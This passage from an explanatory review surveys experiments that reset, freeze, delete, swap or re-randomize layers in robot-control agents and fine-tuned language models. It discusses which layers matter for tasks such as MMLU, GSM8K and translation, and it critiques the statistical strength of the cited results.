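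The later layers generally became robust to rewinding after a few epochs. Agents trained with randomized visuals took longer, as one might expect if a harder task requires more learning. In the Jaco agent with randomized visuals and no joint positions, resetting any layer to its initial weights hurt performance.

Resetting the recurrent layer to its initial weights did little harm in nearly all the agents, although training had changed those weights noticeably. The researchers then held the layer's internal state constant at its average value, so that it could no longer carry information forward. Success rates fell by 1 to 8 percentage points in agents trained with fixed visuals, but by 16 to 33 points in those trained with randomized visuals. For the Jaco agents with joint positions, the success rate of the randomized group fell from 99.1% to 74.6%. The agents trained with randomized visuals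 therefore needed memory, which the recurrent layer could apparently provide even with its random initial weights.

### What changes in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the natural reset target is a layer's pretrained weights, as in the transfer-learning and CLIP experiments described earlier. Researchers therefore measure how far a layer has moved from those weights, and a reset removes only what fine-tuning added. Even if resetting a layer does no harm, the network may depend on what that layer learned in pretraining. Resetting all the layers together restores the pretrained model rather than a random network. A reset can also improve performance on an older skill that fine-tuning damaged.

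Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five language models on five datasets each, then reset small groups of consecutive layers and measured the test loss. The ranking of groups was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations from 0.607 to 0.873 depending on the model. Neighbouring groups share most of their layers, which smooths the rankings and makes high correlations easier to get.

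The ranking could also be predicted before fine-tuning. Groups centred on a layer whose outputs differed most from those of its neighbours tended to have the highest reset costs, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.97 in magnitude across five models that had already had some instruction training. In the only purely pretrained model tested, the correlation was weak or absent. Tuning just five layers of a seven-billion-parameter chat model reduced the loss faster when those layers were the ones that differed most from their neighbours than when they were the ones that differed least.

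#### Different layers for different tasks

The same layers can be critical for one task and harm performance on another. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) continued the pretraining of Gemma-3-4b on text in 32 languages, then reset six consecutive layers at a time to their weights from before this training. The table shows the change in reading comprehension accuracy and in ChrF, a translation score based on matching characters.

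| Layers reset | Comprehension (points) | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.26 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.75 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.47 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.28 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.50 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.00 |

The extra training lowered comprehension from about 70% to 60%, and resetting layers 10 to 15 recovered roughly three-fifths of that loss. The model's translations depended heavily on what layers 27 to 32 had learned, but someone who tested only comprehension would class those layers as ambient.

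#### Mismatches in the first few updates

The outcome also depends on when the experimenter saves the fine-tuned weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, 2026) fine-tuned three language-model-based speech recognizers to transcribe Chinese dialects. In the runs they examined, recognition got worse within the first few updates and then recovered. They built some hybrids with pretrained layers up to a certain depth and fine-tuned layers above it, and others with the fine-tuned layers below and the pretrained layers above.

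The depth at which the two sets of layers were most mismatched varied between models and from one update to the next. By the tenth update, the mismatch was generally smaller and more even. Resetting layers during the collapse could therefore make some stand out that would look unremarkable a few updates later.

### Supervised fine-tuning in OLMo2 and Mistral

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example instructions with good answers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, April 2026) measured how far layers moved and what happened when the researchers exchanged them. It covers OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and Mistral-7B.

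Fine-tuning changed the last layers most. In OLMo2-13B, the norm of the change in a layer's attention weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the final one. The models' internal activations showed the same trend. In OLMo2-32B, the similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions' activations stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The weight measurements leave out the feed-forward blocks, so they don't capture each layer's full change.

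#### Block swaps

Zhao and colleagues then exchanged blocks of layers between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Putting a pretrained block into the fine-tuned model resets those layers, and putting a fine-tuned block into the pretrained model tests retention. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, exchanging the first fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, exchanging the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and exchanging middle layers raised it by 0.003.

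These effects are tiny. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so 0.001 is about 14 questions, and the sampling error of a single score would be about 0.004. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but the figures have no uncertainty estimates. Zhao and colleagues report a consistent trend across datasets and models, and attribute the small effects to how little the pretrained and fine-tuned models differ. That may be right, but it also means there is little difference on MMLU to trace to particular layers. By themselves, the swaps are very weak evidence that the middle layers are special.

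#### Training only some layers

The evidence from selective tuning is stronger. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They divided each model into five equal segments and trained the added matrices in only some segments, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. The table gives accuracy (%) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

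| Model | All layers | Best segments | First or last fifth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 19 | — | 13.5 (last) |
| OLMo2-7B | 28 | 37.5 (second fifth) | — |
| OLMo2-13B | 27 | 30 (second to fourth) | 22 (first) |
| OLMo2-32B | 29 | 32 (second and third) | 25 (first) |

If the researchers used all 1,319 test problems, the 9.5-point gap in OLMo2-7B is about five times its sampling error. The 3-point gaps in the larger models are less than twice their sampling error, and the researchers picked the best of several arrangements, a different one for each model. The 7B model's best score is also higher than the 32B model's, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on training details.

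The paper describes the best-performing segment of OLMo2-7B as "upper-middle", but its own notation puts that segment in the second fifth of the network from the input. *DiaBlo* (2025), using a different tuning method, trained one quarter of Llama3-8B at a time and reported GSM8K scores of 60.67% for layers 0 to 7, 58.92% for layers 8 to 15, 40.47% for layers 16 to 23 and 31.63% for layers 24 to 31. The first quarter therefore did about as well as the second. The two studies agree more closely that training only the last layers works poorly.

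Selective tuning and block swaps measure different things, so the GSM8K result can't make up for the small effects on MMLU. A swap tests changes that the layers learned while training together. Selective tuning trains one segment while the rest stays frozen, so that segment may learn things it would never have learned if all the layers had trained. The results are another reason not to judge a layer's importance by how far its weights moved. The last layers moved farthest in full fine-tuning, but training only those layers worked badly in OLMo2-1B.

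#### Freezing before training and resetting afterwards

Freezing a layer before fine-tuning and resetting it afterwards both leave it with its pretrained weights, but the other layers end up with different weights. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) found that training the whole model and then resetting part of it worked better than freezing that part from the start. The paper explains that updates the final model doesn't need can still help the other parts to train. Ahuja and Blevins also found that resetting worked better for translation. Resetting layers 5 to 10 helped most of their models, whereas freezing them brought no improvement in three of five language families. For comprehension, freezing layers 10 to 15 worked well.

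The opposite test, copying trained layers into another model, can fail even when training those layers mattered. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) studied text encoders that improved after a period of next-word prediction. Freezing the lowest eight layers during that period lowered the score from 61.6% to 59.3%, while freezing the middle layers lowered it only to 61.2%. But copying the trained low layers into a model that had skipped this period made it worse than either original model, because its upper layers had adapted to different low layers.

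### Deleting or swapping layers

Many studies of language models delete layers instead of resetting them. The table compares a residual block's output after each intervention, where x is the block's input and F(x) is what the block adds to it.

| Intervention | The block passes on | What the damage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | x | The need for everything the block adds |
| Re-initialization | x + F(x) with initial weights | The need for all of its training |
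| Reset to pretrained weights | x + F(x) with pretrained weights | The need for its fine-tuning |

Suppose a block adds 1.00 to a feature after pretraining and 1.05 after fine-tuning. Deleting the block removes 1.05, while resetting it to its pretrained weights removes only 0.05. Deletion and re-initialization give similar results when the initial weights are so small that the untrained block adds almost nothing. The results can differ greatly when random weights are useful, as in the robots' recurrent layers.

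Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Middle layers were robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

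Swapping two layers keeps their trained weights and changes only their order, so it measures how much the order matters. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to shortcuts, which let a network combine many short paths. This resembles the explanation for ambient blocks in ResNets, but the experiment doesn't show that the middle layers could work without their training.

#### Recent maps of important layers

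The results of deletion studies from 2025 differ less for the early layers than for the rest. *ADEPT* (2025) masked each layer in turn and found that the layers most needed for general knowledge were concentrated early, and that importance declined toward the output. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) found that mathematics depended on a few layers in Qwen and Llama models, and that the same layers stayed critical after instruction tuning, distillation (training on another model's outputs) and reinforcement learning.

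The paper infers that later training refines these layers without reorganizing them. But deleting a layer removes what it learned in pretraining as well as what it learned later. If the pretrained contribution is much larger, the map would look the same even if some other layer had learned a great deal in later training. Resetting each layer of the tuned models to its pretrained weights would test the inference.

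Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced each layer of a 30-layer model with the average of its neighbours. Perplexity rose by 63,419% for layer 11 and fell by 0.6% for layer 17. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model with 135 million parameters and ten test sentences. The study also lists the first and last layers as redundant, with no change in perplexity, but neither has two neighbours to average. The last layer was not redundant, since adding noise to it raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289.

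In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) tested model designs by training models from scratch with feed-forward blocks in only some layers. They enlarged these blocks to keep the total size constant. Models with the blocks concentrated in the middle 70% of layers beat the standard design on several tasks. But the rest of the network could adapt to the missing blocks from the start of training, so a standard model might still fail if its outer feed-forward blocks were removed after training.

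### Language models with random layers

Re-initialization is still rare in pretrained language models. Mason-Williams and colleagues did it in Pythia-1B in 2026, but a limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that re-initializes whole layers of a larger model. The closest experiments replace only part of a layer, using new random values rather than the initial weights.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) re-randomized the feed-forward block of one layer in a 12-layer GPT-2 and left its attention weights as trained. According to the paper, standard initial weights are small and centred on zero, so the new block at first disturbs the network only mildly. Re-randomizing the block is therefore close to deleting it.

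*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped the weights of a matrix into clusters with shared values, then randomized those values. Early layers were generally the most fragile. Randomizing the values in one matrix of layer 1 raised an instruction-tuned model's perplexity to 2,260. But the highest perplexity, 665,943, came from scrambling the rank order of the values in a late layer of a small model. Distorting the values while keeping their order did far less harm in middle and late layers, where perplexity stayed within 1.1 times its original level.

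These partial tests can't show whether a large language model has ambient layers in the original sense, because resetting a layer to its exact initial values may work even when fresh values fail. Pythia's larger models also have public checkpoints, so researchers could reset their layers to the initial weights without training anything new.
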